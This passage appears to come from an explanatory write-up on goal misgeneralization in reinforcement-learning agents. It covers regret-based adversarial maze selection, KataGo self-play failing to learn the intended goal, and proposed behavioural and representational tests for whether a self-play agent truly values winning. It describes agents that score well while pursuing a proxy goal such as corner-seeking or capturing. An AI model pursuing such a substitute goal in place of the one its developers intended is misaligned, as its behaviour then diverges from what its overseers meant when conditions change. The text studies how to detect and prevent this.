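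Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so learning to look for the cheese would raise its average by only 0.01. If an adversary instead chooses the mazes to maximize regret, the gap between the best possible result in a maze and the mouse's own result, the mouse can gain up to 1 by changing its goal. This is because the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is reachable but somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes. An adversary that only tried to make the mouse fail could choose mazes with no route to the cheese, but the regret in those is 0 because no policy could do better.

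The paper proves that a policy can have a near-optimal average score and still pursue the wrong goal, but that this can't happen if its worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible. In experiments on small grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

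This is direct evidence that an adaptive adversary can help an agent learn the intended goal. The adversary here chose mazes, but an opponent in a game has less freedom. It can favour the intended goal only by steering play into positions where winning and a substitute, such as capturing stones, require different moves. It also has to find those positions, and KataGo's copies of itself failed to find the ones involving rings. The opponent can't change the rules either, so if winning requires the same kind of move throughout training, ordinary self-play can't teach an agent to prefer winning over making that kind of move.

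### Tests for a self-play agent

A fair test has to distinguish between goals that fit the training results equally well, and it has to be one the agent could pass if it had the goal. A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows how this might work. The agent sees whether it faces the rock, paper or scissors player and whether the rules are ordinary or reversed, which gives six situations. It trains on all of them except the scissors player under reversed rules.

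In the missing situation, the winning move is paper. An agent that carries over its habit against scissors players will choose rock, and one that memorized five separate replies has no reply ready. One right answer could be luck, so researchers would need a larger game with many missing combinations. Agents in such games should also pass several further tests:

1. The agent shows separately that it can recognize its opponent and read the rules.
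2. The agent gives up things that usually accompany winning when they no longer help. A capture-the-flag agent, for example, should abandon a tag that earns internal reward if going for it would cost its team the match.
3. One set of values for wins, draws and losses predicts the agent's choices against opponents that researchers didn't use to estimate those values. The opponents should make mistakes, so that some replies are clearly better than others.
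4. Changing how the network represents the result of a line of play changes the agent's choice accordingly, while changes of the same size elsewhere in the network don't.

The first three tests concern behaviour, and an agent that passed all three would have a goal in the sense used here. The fourth checks whether the agent represents that goal.

Researchers should also run the same tests on a copy of the network from before self-play and on one trained for equally long against a frozen opponent. The second network might also pass if the rules varied enough. Only a difference between these networks and the self-play agent would show that the shifting opponents had contributed to the goal.
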